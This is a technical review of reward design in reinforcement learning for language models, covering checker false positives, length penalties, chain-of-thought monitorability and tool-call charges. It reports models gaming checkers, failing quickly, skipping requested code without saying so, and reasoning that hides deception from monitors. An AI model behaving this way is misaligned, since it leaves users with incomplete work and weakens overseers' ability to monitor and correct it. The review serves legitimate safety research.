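Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct responses fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. This happened in all five runs. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of the final responses were correct. Each run needed only about 72 audits.

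They also prove that nobody can detect accepted errors from the training record alone if its only information about correctness is the checker's verdicts. The record would look the same if every accepted response were right. A developer needs another source of information, such as an audit, a larger test suite or the renaming test.

### Evidence that false positives may not grow

Ordinary test suites can be less harmful than these examples suggest. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps. A rewarded program counted as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the larger set.

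False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. On new tasks, the model trained with more tests did only 0.20 percentage points better, and a gap above 0.75 points was unlikely, according to the analysis. The share of false positives also didn't grow in two other small models, even when Zhang doubled the training to 800 steps.

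Zhang audited all 2,821 false positives and confirmed that about 48% contained wrong code. Most of the others came from faults in the larger test suite or disagreements about what the task required. Models made the same kinds of errors before this training, which suggests that training preserved the errors instead of teaching the models to exploit the tests. The models were small and the training runs were short, so larger models might still learn to exploit the tests.

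Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest that the conflicting results may be explained by how many tasks accept the same wrong answer. They trained a tiny model, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker always accepted the right answer and one wrong one, and the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

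Under GRPO, the false-positive share of rewarded responses fell by about 10 percentage points, from roughly 13%, when each wrong answer was rewarded on only one problem. The share rose by about 66 points when the same wrong answer was rewarded on all 64 problems.

The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so each problem that accepts an answer pushes its probability up everywhere, and each problem that rejects it pushes the probability down. In a simplified case, the push from other problems depends on

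u − V,

where u is the fraction of problems that accept the wrong answer and V is the model's current pass rate. If half the problems accept it, other problems push it up while the model passes 30% of the time and down once the model passes 70% of the time. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the link between sharing and false positives disappeared.

Some errors in a checker are therefore more urgent to fix than others. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. Removing a wrong answer that the checker accepted everywhere left the model 8 percentage points more accurate than removing scattered errors. With a larger learning rate, the difference was 38 points.

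The explanation fits much of the other evidence. Listing the labels works on every train puzzle, and copying the hint works on every prompt in Moya and colleagues' task, while a gap in a Python test suite usually affects one task. But nobody has measured the key quantities in the larger experiments, and Zhang's false positives stayed level instead of fading. Egashira and colleagues also found that rare behaviours can fade even when the checker accepts them on every problem, so wide acceptance isn't enough to make a behaviour more common.

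### Better first tries, less variety

Pass-fail training often raises a model's chance of success on the first try but narrows the range of solutions that appear over many separate tries, so it doesn't simply make models better at brute-force search. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, analyses this trade-off with a model that chooses among a fixed set of strategies. Training shifts probability towards the strategies that succeed most often overall and away from the others.

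Suppose strategy A solves 70% of tasks and strategy B solves only the other 30%. Before training, the model picks each strategy half the time. After training, it picks A 90% of the time.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success with one try | 50% | 66% |
| Success with ten tries | 99.9% | 90% |

The trained model is better on its first try, but it rarely uses the only strategy that works on B's tasks. Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some tasks, any gain in average first-try success must lower success on at least one task. If the hardest tasks are among those where success falls, the original model overtakes the trained one when both get many tries. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every task, the model can shift to it without lowering success on any task.

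Liu also examined published results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. On Omni-MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, its lead over the original model shrank as the number of tries grew:

| Tries per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in percentage points | +14.9 | +14.4 | +10.4 | +3.0 | −0.8 |

The reversal at 256 tries is small. On MATH500, an easier set, the original model never caught up within 256 tries. Other researchers argue that longer training can expand what a model can solve. Liu's theorem can't rule this out for real models, because it assumes training only changes how often the model uses existing strategies and never adds or improves one.

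A trained agent can therefore try more things within each attempt while varying less from one attempt to the next. For example, it might test many small changes to a patch in every run but look for the bug in the same place in all ten runs. If that place is wrong, the extra runs would add little. This is plausible, but Liu's data don't include how much the agent tries within each attempt.

### When brute force is a sound method

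Brute force is a good choice when each try takes little time and the check covers the whole goal. If any solution to an equation will do, a program can test every whole number up to a million in moments, using substitution to check whether each one works. Listing cases can also be a legitimate method. A table of the days in each month, for example, covers every case that can arise if it handles leap years.

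The train puzzles fail the second condition because their goal is a rule that works for other trains, but the label checker tests only the trains in the puzzle. A program that hard-codes the outputs of known tests fails for the same reason, though it can earn partial credit. Repeated tries can also be wasteful, as when web agents run far more searches than a question needs.

An exhaustive search can't identify the intended answer if several answers pass the check. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested this on 659 cryptarithms, puzzles in which symbols stand for digits. A program that searched all the possibilities answered 69.3% correctly. In 25.8% of the puzzles, the examples were ambiguous, so more searching would not have helped. Language models trained on the same puzzles got 1% to 7% right. An agent does better on a search like this by writing and running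 a program than by working through the cases in its own reasoning.

Formal proof is close to the ideal case for repeated tries. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), coding agents write machine-checkable proofs about software fixes and can call a proof checker as they work. The checker processes only the agent's file, so its verdict can't reveal a hidden answer, and a failed proof does no harm. Agents that started with a specification called the checker about 3.3 times per task. Retrying until the proof passes is sound if the specification matches what the user wants. If the agent writes the specification, it can end up with a valid proof of the wrong property.

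## Length penalties and their side effects

A length penalty lowers the reward as a response gets longer, so a short correct answer gets a higher reward than a long one. It affects training even when all eight attempts in a group pass, when a pure pass-fail reward would have no effect. Length penalties make responses shorter. How much accuracy falls depends on how large the penalty is and which responses it applies to.

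### The main designs

In this table, L is the length of a response in tokens.

| Design | Correct answer earns | Wrong answer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction per token, correct answers only | 1 − gL | 0 |
| Deduction per token, all answers | 1 − gL | −gL |
| Soft budget | 1 − d | −d |
| Comparison with other correct answers | 1 − α·σ((L − m)/s) | 0 |
| Bonus for the shortest correct attempt | 1, plus a bonus if it is the shortest | 0 |

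In the first two designs, g is the deduction for each token.

A soft budget has a limit T and a buffer C. The deduction is zero up to T − C tokens, then rises in a straight line to 1 at T. If T is 16,000 and C is 4,000, a response of 14,000 tokens loses 0.5. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) compares this with a hard budget, which cuts the response off at the limit. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), training within a limit of 4,096 tokens made answers shorter, and adding a penalty shortened them further without reducing accuracy.

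The comparison with other correct answers comes from *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025). The terms m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the model's correct answers to the same problem, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A 9,000-token answer to a hard problem therefore isn't penalized more just because easy problems need only 500 tokens. The penalty strength α is below 1, so a correct answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one, however long it is.

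Some developers also weaken the penalty on harder problems, judging difficulty by the number of correct attempts in the group. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, multiply the length term by the group's pass rate, so two passes in eight attempts reduce the penalty to a quarter of its full strength. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the factor 1 − e^(−αδ), where δ is the number of correct attempts. At α = 0.2, the factor is 0.33 for two correct attempts and 0.80 for eight.

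### When a less accurate answer earns more

Suppose that a model can answer a question in two ways. A long answer of 8,000 tokens is right 80% of the time, and a short answer of 2,000 tokens is right 70% of the time. If only correct answers pay, the expected rewards are

0.8 × (1 − 8,000g) and 0.7 × (1 − 2,000g).

At g = 0.00002, both answers earn 0.672. With any larger deduction, the short answer earns more than the long one, even though it is less accurate. At g = 0.00005, for example, the short answer earns 0.63 and the long one 0.48.

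In general, if the long answer has length L₁ and pass rate p₁, and the short one L₂ and p₂, the break-even point is

g = (p₁ − p₂)/(p₁L₁ − p₂L₂).

The break-even point varies a lot between tasks. If both answers pass 95% of the time, any deduction favours the short one, as it should. If the long answer passes 40% of the time and the short one 10%, the break-even point is 0.0001, five times as high as before. The same g can therefore remove padding from one task and useful reasoning from another.

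Giving up some accuracy is sometimes reasonable. If g reflects the actual cost of a token relative to the value of a right answer, the short answer is better above the break-even point. But a developer who picks g by watching response length may make this trade unintentionally.

Arora and Zanette's penalty also has a break-even point. If half of the correct answers are long and half are short, (L − m)/s is +1 for the long ones and −1 for the short ones, and the sigmoid gives 0.73 and 0.27. A short answer that is ten percentage points less likely to be correct then earns more on average once α exceeds about 0.25. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, the result would be the same if the two lengths were 2,100 and 2,000 tokens. With α = 0.4, the model would earn more by giving up those ten points of accuracy to save 100 tokens.

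Arora and Zanette analyse a simplified case in which shortening answers doesn't reduce accuracy. They assume that the model can learn any set of responses and that every question has a correct response it could give. A model that meets both conditions can answer every question correctly, so it doesn't have to give up accuracy for shorter answers. The model in the example doesn't meet both conditions, because its accuracy can't get above 80%.

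A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way for only 100 steps used about 50% fewer tokens on grade-school mathematics with similar accuracy, 30% fewer on harder problems with a loss of about 1%, and 16% fewer on a competition with slightly higher accuracy.

### Quick failure on hard tasks

Charging wrong answers as well changes the incentive most on tasks that the model rarely solves. Suppose that 8,000 tokens of reasoning succeed 5% of the time, 2,000 tokens succeed 1% of the time, and a 100-token answer never does. With g = 0.00002, the expected rewards are:

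| Length | Chance of a pass | Only correct answers pay | All answers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 5% | +0.042 | −0.110 |
| 2,000 tokens | 1% | +0.010 | −0.030 |
| 100 tokens | 0% | 0 | −0.002 |

If the length penalty applies only to correct answers, the longest attempt is still the best choice. If it applies to all answers, an agent that is unlikely to pass does best by failing immediately. For example, if the penalty for 8,000 tokens is 16% of the reward for passing, an attempt of that length is worth making only if it passes more than 16% of the time, or slightly less if the alternative is a 100-token failure.

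A small g doesn't solve this under GRPO. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail, four after 2,000 tokens and four after 8,000. Their rewards are −0.04 and −0.16, so their advantages are +0.06 and −0.06. The original version of GRPO then divides these by the standard deviation, which is also 0.06, and gets +1 and −1. These are the same advantages as in a group where four attempts pass and four fail. Making g a thousand times smaller wouldn't change them, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. So when every attempt at a task fails, training pushes the model towards shorter failures.

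Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, prove a general version of this result. A length term added to the reward keeps its fixed weight even when a model's attempts hardly differ in success, so the model can raise its reward just by writing less. They found that training collapsed with Kimi k1.5's length penalty, which applies to long wrong answers as well as long correct ones. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes an earlier method, Short-RL, whose training became more stable when the length penalty applied only to correct answers, and calls the reason an open question. Part of the reason is plausibly that penalizing long wrong answers gives a model an incentive to fail quickly.

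A severe penalty for running over the limit can have a similar effect. *Towards Flash Thinking* gives −1 to a response that exceeds the maximum length and 0 to a wrong answer. Suppose that an attempt near the limit will finish correctly with probability c and otherwise run over. Continuing earns c − (1 − c), or 2c − 1, on average. If c is below 0.5, that average is negative, so the model does better by stopping and guessing, since even a wrong answer earns 0.

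Exempting wrong answers from the length penalty, however, gives the model no incentive to stop working on a hopeless task, and wrong answers contain plenty of padding. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method called Autothink that goes further and raises the reward for a wrong answer as it gets longer. This is meant to encourage thorough attempts, but it would also reward padding.

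### Two faults in a fixed deduction

Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed deduction per token has two faults under GRPO, even when it applies only to correct answers. They call one the dilution of the length baseline. Suppose that two of eight attempts pass, with 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and that the deduction per token, g, is 0.00002. The rewards are 0.92, 0.84 and six zeros, with an average of 0.22. The 4,000-token answer gets an advantage of +0.70, down from +0.75 without the penalty, even though it is shorter than the average correct answer.

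This happens because the failures count as zeros in the average. In Peng and colleagues' derivation, the advantage of a correct answer in a group with n passes out of G is

(1 − n/G) − g(L − (n/G) × L̄),

where L̄ is the average length of the correct answers. The formula compares L with a fraction of that average, here 1,500 tokens instead of 6,000. The lower the pass rate, the more every correct answer loses.

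The averaging doesn't distort the reward, however. Under this penalty, a pass is worth less than 1 while a failure still loses nothing, and the advantages reflect that. Comparing lengths only among correct answers, as Peng and colleagues do, changes the incentive. Short correct answers gain what long ones lose, so a pass is worth as much on average as it was without the penalty. There is still a break-even point, though. In the example with 8,000 and 2,000 tokens, their method favours the short answer if its strength setting is above about 0.39.

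A length penalty can also give a correct answer a negative advantage. If six attempts pass with 2,000 tokens each, one passes with 10,000 and one fails, the long correct answer gets a reward of 0.80 against a group average of 0.82, so training makes it less likely. DRPO, one of the methods that Nohara and colleagues compare, avoids this by reinforcing every correct answer while giving shorter ones more weight.

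The other fault Peng and colleagues describe is that the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem. A penalty mild enough for hard problems may be too weak to remove padding from easy ones, while a stronger penalty may cut reasoning that hard problems need. They tested their method on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, which they trained on 2,470 competition problems.

| Training | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (AIME 2025) |
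|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 85.1%, 1,921 tokens | 25.0%, 11,202 tokens |
| Fixed deduction per token | 76.1%, 421 tokens | 23.3%, 10,160 tokens |
| Peng and colleagues' method | 85.0%, 1,211 tokens | 26.5%, 9,616 tokens |

Their method clearly did better than the fixed deduction, but the results don't fit the explanation about difficulty very well. The fixed deduction did the most damage on easy problems, where it cut the text by over three quarters and accuracy by nine percentage points. On hard problems, it lowered accuracy by less than two points. A second model showed the same pattern, losing 10 points on easy problems and about 3 on hard ones. The deduction was therefore too strong for easy problems rather than too weak. The gain of 1.5 points on AIME is also uncertain because the competition has only 30 problems.

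### Rescaling the reward

Li, Lou and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor that falls with length, instead of subtracting something from it. If R is the original reward and L̄ is now the average length of all attempts in the group, the new reward is

R / (1 + αL/L̄).

A wrong answer earns zero at any length, so the model gains nothing by failing quickly. With a pass-fail reward, this amounts to penalizing length only in correct answers. It also has a break-even point. If the model gives the long and the short answer equally often, the short one earns more once α exceeds 0.125. Li, Lou and colleagues therefore choose α so that the penalty doesn't usually turn the advantage of a good attempt negative. Multiplying makes more difference when the reward can fall between 0 and 1, because the penalty then grows smoothly with the quality of the response.

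They compared several methods after 800 training steps:

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 41.0%, 12,885 tokens | 87.2%, 5,788 tokens |
| Cut off at about 4,000 tokens | 32.5%, 3,419 tokens | 86.5%, 1,438 tokens |
| Cut off at about 8,000 tokens | 34.8%, 6,684 tokens | 87.6%, 2,918 tokens |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty, strength 0.01 | 41.4%, 9,544 tokens | 76.0%, 1,349 tokens |
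| Arora and Zanette's penalty, strength 0.2 | 41.3%, 10,412 tokens | 60.5%, 1,265 tokens |
| Rescaling | 44.0%, 8,760 tokens | 88.7%, 2,405 tokens |

A fixed budget worked well on MATH500, where about 1,400 tokens were enough, but lowered scores on the harder AIME by six to nine points. Arora and Zanette's penalty left AIME scores unchanged but lowered MATH500 scores by up to 27 points, far more than in their own experiment. The longer training may have given a slight bias towards short answers more time to build up.

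A strength of 0.01 did surprisingly large harm, given that a correct answer can lose at most 0.01 of its reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could be responsible. When all attempts at an easy problem pass, their rewards differ only by the length penalty, and the division turns even tiny differences into advantages of ordinary size. This might also explain the damage to easy problems in Peng and colleagues' experiment. But the rescaling method uses the same division and didn't have this problem, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

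### Reinforcing the shortest correct attempt

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Compression Regularization*, use a bonus instead of a length penalty. They keep the pass-fail reward unchanged and add the bonus to the advantage of the shortest correct attempt in each group. If only one attempt in eight passes, it gets the bonus however long it is. Short failures gain nothing, because no attempt gets the bonus when all of them fail. A lucky guess can still get the bonus if it is the shortest correct attempt.

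They trained two models on the same problems with different methods. The table shows average accuracy and length across seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4%, 8,809 tokens | 68.9%, 9,250 tokens |
| Pass-fail reward only | 69.5%, 5,689 tokens | 70.6%, 5,998 tokens |
| Bonus for the shortest correct attempt | 71.3%, 4,716 tokens | 71.7%, 5,133 tokens |
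| Soft budget | 66.3%, 4,712 tokens | 67.6%, 4,311 tokens |
| Kimi-style penalty | 60.3%, 2,993 tokens | 64.4%, 3,967 tokens |

The pass-fail reward alone shortened responses by about a third, so a developer who compares a penalized model only with the untrained one will overestimate the penalty's effect. The Kimi-style penalty reduced accuracy the most, but it also shortened responses the most. The fairest comparison is between the bonus and the soft budget in the smaller model, because both produced responses of about 4,700 tokens. The model trained with the bonus was five percentage points more accurate.

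Wang and colleagues also measured how a penalty's effect changes during training. At first, shorter attempts in a group were more likely to be correct than longer ones. As training continued, this correlation weakened towards zero, and accuracy fell. Stronger penalties shortened responses faster but lowered accuracy more for the same reduction in length. The likely reason is that the model drops padding first and then starts to drop useful reasoning.

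Wang and colleagues define a model as overthinking if its shorter attempts are correct more often than its longer ones. This pattern is a useful warning sign of padding but doesn't prove it, since attempts that have gone wrong also tend to run long.

### Charging only for text after the answer

A penalty on total length applies equally to a calculation and to a fourth check of the same result. *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two by finding the sentence where the model's final answer first appears and penalizing only the reasoning after it.

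In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, that later text made up 39.8% of the reasoning in correct responses and 42.5% in wrong ones. On 500 mathematics problems, the first complete answer matched the final one about 96% of the time, so most of the later checking didn't change the answer. Some of it did harm, since 23% of the responses that hadn't finished their reasoning within 8,192 tokens already contained the right answer.

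Training with this deduction shortened responses by 52.8% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 56.7% in a 7-billion-parameter one, while accuracy improved by 16.3% and 11.5%. Accuracy probably improved partly because more responses finished before the limit. One weakness is that the deduction discourages further checking, which can matter in the cases, about 4%, where the model changed its first answer. Another is that a model could reduce the deduction without writing less by doing the same checks before it first states its answer.

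### A code-judging agent that needed long attempts

Most of these experiments use mathematics problems that a model answers in a single response. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a penalty to an agent, a 35-billion-parameter model they trained to judge solutions to programming-contest problems. The agent can write and run its own tests, and to reject a program, it must produce an input that makes the program fail.

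The first reward Deng and colleagues describe covered only the verdict, and it made the agent do too little. Because 85% of the training programs were faulty, the agent could usually earn the reward by rejecting a program without testing it. Tool calls fell from 4.9 per attempt to below one, and its accuracy on other programs stayed between 56% and 58%. Deng and colleagues then moved most of the reward to finding an input that actually breaks the program.

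With this reward, responses grew longer, and more attempts ran out of time. The researchers added a penalty with several conditions. An attempt loses 0.6 only if

- its reward before the penalty is at least 0.9,
- at least a quarter of the group shares the top reward, and
- it is longer than the upper quartile of those top-scoring attempts.

If four of eight attempts share the top reward, the length penalty usually applies only to the longest of the four. It doesn't apply to failures or to rare successes on hard programs. This avoids creating an incentive to fail quickly, and a long success still gets a higher reward than a typical failure.

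Even this careful penalty had a downside when the researchers applied it all the time. The median response fell from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens and the median number of turns from 10 to 7, but the share of faulty programs that the agent broke also fell, from 62.3% to 59.1%. That drop is small and comes from a single comparison, so chance may explain some of it. But one would expect a drop if the agent sometimes skipped the test that would have found the bug. The penalty applies only where several attempts succeed, yet the habit of stopping early can spread to harder programs.

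Deng and colleagues therefore switched the penalty on and off in alternating phases, so the agent could practise longer searches between periods of shortening. Compared with a run without length control, this produced shorter responses and fewer timeouts, and avoided a late decline in average reward. Other developers adjust the penalty's strength instead. The survey describes one method that varies the penalty with the model's accuracy, and another that limits the reward for brevity to prevent responses from collapsing early in training.

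### What a reader can learn from shorter reasoning

A model's written reasoning helps it find answers, but it also lets people or other models check how it found them. Monitorability is how well such a reader can tell what drove an answer. Suppose the agent working on DeepChem writes, "The test probably removes one row, so I'll just subtract one." That sentence would help a reader catch the shortcut, but it doesn't help the patch pass, so a length penalty rewards the model for leaving it out.

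OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) lists limits on reasoning length among the ways reinforcement learning could make models harder to monitor. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, names length penalties specifically. The researchers built 13 evaluations. Some insert a hint into a task and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint changed the answer. Others check whether a monitor can predict misbehaviour such as reward hacking.

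OpenAI found that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. A smaller model reasoning for longer could nearly match the ability of a larger model at low effort while being much easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing and the slight loss of ability a "monitorability tax". These comparisons mostly vary how long a model reasons when someone uses it, so they don't show what happens when a length penalty trains a model to be brief. Two of OpenAI's large training runs didn't noticeably reduce monitorability, but the evaluation doesn't isolate the effect of a length penalty in them.

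### Conflicting results on hints

Two studies tested trained models more directly and reached opposite conclusions. Both used multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. When a model switches to B because of the remark, researchers call its reasoning faithful if it cites the remark as a reason.

Arora and Zanette found that their length penalty made reasoning less faithful, but *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a LessWrong post by Luc Feron and a co-author, found that the same kind of penalty made it more faithful. Feron and the co-author used Arora and Zanette's formula to train two models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and tested them on 5,000 questions.

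The main difference is what counts as faithful. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". Feron and a co-author asked another language model whether the reasoning said that the answer depended on the hint. A response like "the professor says B, but I should work it out myself" passes the word search but fails the stricter test. When Feron and the co-author applied the stricter test to Arora and Zanette's own models, faithfulness rose with the penalty. With the word search, their results were close to the original ones. The position of the hint in the prompt also changed the rates considerably.

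The two results are therefore compatible. A penalty can make a model less likely to mention a hint but more likely to admit relying on it. The stricter test is a better measure of honesty, but when mentions fall, a monitor that looks for any sign of outside influence has less to detect.

Shorter responses might be more faithful regardless of training. To check this, Feron and the co-author used the original model's faithfulness at each length to calculate how faithful it would be overall if it wrote shorter responses more often. The change in length accounted for only about 41% of the increase in faithfulness under the strongest penalty, and they have no explanation for the rest. The penalized model was also more likely to report using the hint when asked afterwards, even when given the original model's reasoning instead of its own.

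This is fairly good evidence that a length penalty doesn't have to make reasoning less honest, at least in small models. But the test includes only answers that switched to the hinted option, and the penalized model may have switched on different questions. The strongest training cut responses to about 15% of their original length, and even shorter reasoning might leave no room to admit using the hint.

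The same post describes a side effect that is harder to detect. The researchers asked the original and penalized versions of the 4-billion-parameter model to count the errors in a long text with one misspelled word. The original model checked every word and was right 94% of the time. The penalized model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked the text paragraph by paragraph instead. It went back to checking every word when asked to work step by step.

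In another task, models had to move one method out of a class and return the complete code. The most heavily penalized model often left out the methods that came later in the class. Those methods needed no changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need one, performance recovered. The model had done the difficult part of the task and skipped the copying, although the user had asked for both. A language model that read the reasoning couldn't tell that the code would be incomplete. So a penalty may make a model more open about hints but also teach it shortcuts that it never mentions in its reasoning.

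### Longer reasoning and honest answers

Length may affect both the honesty of a model's reasoning and the honesty of its answers, which are different things. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the manager would mean losing a raise. The model had to recommend either the honest option or the deceptive one, immediately or after reasoning for one to 64 sentences.

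Models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered immediately. Reasoning first made honest recommendations more likely, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. This suggests that a length penalty could make a model less honest by shortening its reasoning. The experiment doesn't test that, because the researchers set the reasoning length with instructions rather than training.

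Longer reasoning didn't reveal which answers would be deceptive. Yuan and colleagues asked another model to predict each recommendation from the reasoning that came before it. The model recognized about 97% of the cases that ended in honesty but only 53% of those that ended in deception, which is close to chance. Much of the reasoning read like a balanced list of pros and cons. They think reasoning makes answers more honest partly because deceptive answers are less stable. Rewording the question or sampling again changed deceptive answers far more often than honest ones. If they are right, text that looks like padding could still make an answer more honest.

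### Other causes of declining monitorability

Newer models are becoming harder to monitor, but length penalties may not be the main reason. The system card for OpenAI's Astra model reports that the model's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did (*Astra is hard to monitor*). In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports from its own testing that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

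OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) points to two other causes. Better pretraining and some architecture changes let models solve more problems without writing reasoning, and reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. The first could make a length penalty more harmful, because a model that needs to write less to pass can drop more text without losing reward, including text that a monitor relies on.

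Some of the damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's final output. The reward doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so the model can't learn to fool a particular monitor. They tested this on models whose reasoning they had made less informative, including one trained to compress its reasoning. Monitorability improved in every case, and the model trained to compress its reasoning kept a stable performance on its tasks. The paper leaves open whether a model can keep these gains while reasoning concisely. If it can't, developers will have to decide how much extra text to accept.

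## Charging for tool calls, turns and compute

A length penalty lowers an agent's reward as its text gets longer. But an agent also searches the web, opens files and runs tests, and these actions can take more time and money than the text around them. A cost-aware reward subtracts an amount for each tool call, each turn or the compute used. This amount is hard to set because a call, unlike padding, may return information the agent needs.

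### When another call is worth its price

Suppose that an agent answers a question correctly with probability p₀ from memory and p₁ after a search, and that the search has a price of c. The search is worth making only if

p₁ − p₀ > c.

Some tool calls help only in combination. An agent might need one search to find a person's name and another to look that person up. Its chance of being right could be 10% with no search, still 10% after one and 70% after two. With a penalty of 0.2 per search, the two searches add 0.6 to the chance of being right and 0.4 to the penalty, so both are worth making. An agent that judged each search separately would never make the first one, because it adds nothing by itself.

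A fixed penalty can work badly when tasks differ in difficulty. The last two columns of this table show the gain from searching minus the total penalty.

| Question | Right from memory | Right after searching | Searches needed | Net gain at 0.1 each | Net gain at 0.03 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact | 95% | 97% | 1 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| Single lookup | 20% | 80% | 1 | +0.50 | +0.57 |
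| Five-step question | 5% | 35% | 5 | −0.20 | +0.15 |

A developer who tests a penalty of 0.1 per search on only the first two questions would think it sensible, but it makes the agent guess at the third. A penalty of 0.03 works for all three. If the five searches raised the chance of a correct answer only from 5% to 15%, no single penalty would work. The agent would search on the hard question only if the penalty were below 0.02, and then it would also look up the well-known fact.

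As with a token deduction, giving up on the hard question is reasonable if the penalty reflects what a search really costs, but the developer may have built the agent to answer hard questions. A flat penalty also encourages the agent to fail quickly, as a token deduction on wrong answers does.

### Four ways to charge

Developers have tried several ways to avoid these problems. The table shows the reward for four attempts at the same question under each, with a penalty of 0.05 per call and a budget of six calls.

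| Attempt | Flat charge | Charge above a budget | Charge on successes only | Charge from the cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 4 calls | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Right, 8 calls | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Wrong, 0 calls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 8 calls | −0.40 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |

A budget lets the agent make a set number of calls without penalty, but the developer has to know roughly how many a task needs. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) trained models to use simulated services such as a bank and a calendar, and based each task's budget on a reference solution. If the reference solution uses four calls, the agent may make six before the penalty starts, and a task with a longer solution gets a larger budget.

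They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with no such charge, and with a tight budget that allowed only as many calls as the reference solution used. The table shows its scores on three tool-use tests.

| Charge | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Above the reference number of calls | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| Above about 1.5 times that number | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |

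On the first two tests, the tight budget did worse than no charge, plausibly because it penalized calls an agent needs to explore its environment. The evidence isn't strong, because the BFCL score moved by 6.4 points when Abdelaziz and colleagues changed only the model that generated the training data, about as much as the 6.6-point gap between the two budgets.

If the charge applies only to successful attempts, the agent loses nothing when it fails. If the total charge is k, searching is worthwhile when p₁(1 − k) > p₀. For the five-step question at 0.1 per search, k is 0.5, so searching earns 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175 on average and guessing earns 0.05. Searching is now the better choice, although the same 0.1 per search made the agent guess under a flat charge. This still fails on very long tasks, since a correct answer that took ten searches would earn nothing.

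Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, measure the charge from the cheapest success in the group, so they need neither a reference solution nor a fixed price. They multiply the reward for a right answer by

2/(1 + e^δ), where δ = (C − C_min)/C_min.

C is the number of calls in the attempt, and C_min is the fewest calls in any successful attempt. An attempt with twice C_min calls keeps 54% of its reward, and one with three times C_min keeps 24%. A second factor of the same form applies to tokens, because a model could otherwise make up for fewer calls by writing more.

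They first trained a 30-billion-parameter web research agent to imitate efficient attempts, then used reinforcement learning with different rewards. Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of tool-call rounds.

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Correctness only | Correctness and efficiency | Efficiency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBench-DeepSearch | 74.0%, 13.4 | 78.0%, 15.5 | 77.0%, 10.9 | 44.0%, 1.4 |
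| BrowseComp | 30.9%, 65.5 | 33.9%, 74.1 | 32.8%, 47.2 | 0.7%, 0.2 |
| GAIA | 66.5%, 24.5 | 64.1%, 25.4 | 69.9%, 20.1 | 13.6%, 0.07 |
| HLE | 25.9%, 27.9 | 28.3%, 31.1 | 27.8%, 19.5 | 12.4%, 1.2 |

Rewarding correctness alone increased tool use by 4% to 16% across all four benchmarks and lowered accuracy on GAIA. Adding the efficiency factors cut rounds by 21% to 37% compared with correctness alone. Accuracy fell by about one point or less on three benchmarks and rose by almost six on GAIA. This is good evidence that many of the calls were unnecessary.

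The method depends on luck, because the correct attempt with the fewest calls may be a fluke. The problem is worst when one attempt guesses the right answer without making any calls. C_min is then zero, and the published formula adds only a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, so every right answer that took even one call gets almost no reward. If one of eight attempts guesses correctly and the other seven search and are also right, the guess gets an advantage of +0.875 and the other seven get −0.125 each. Such guesses should be rare on long research tasks, but on easier questions the formula could train an agent not to check.

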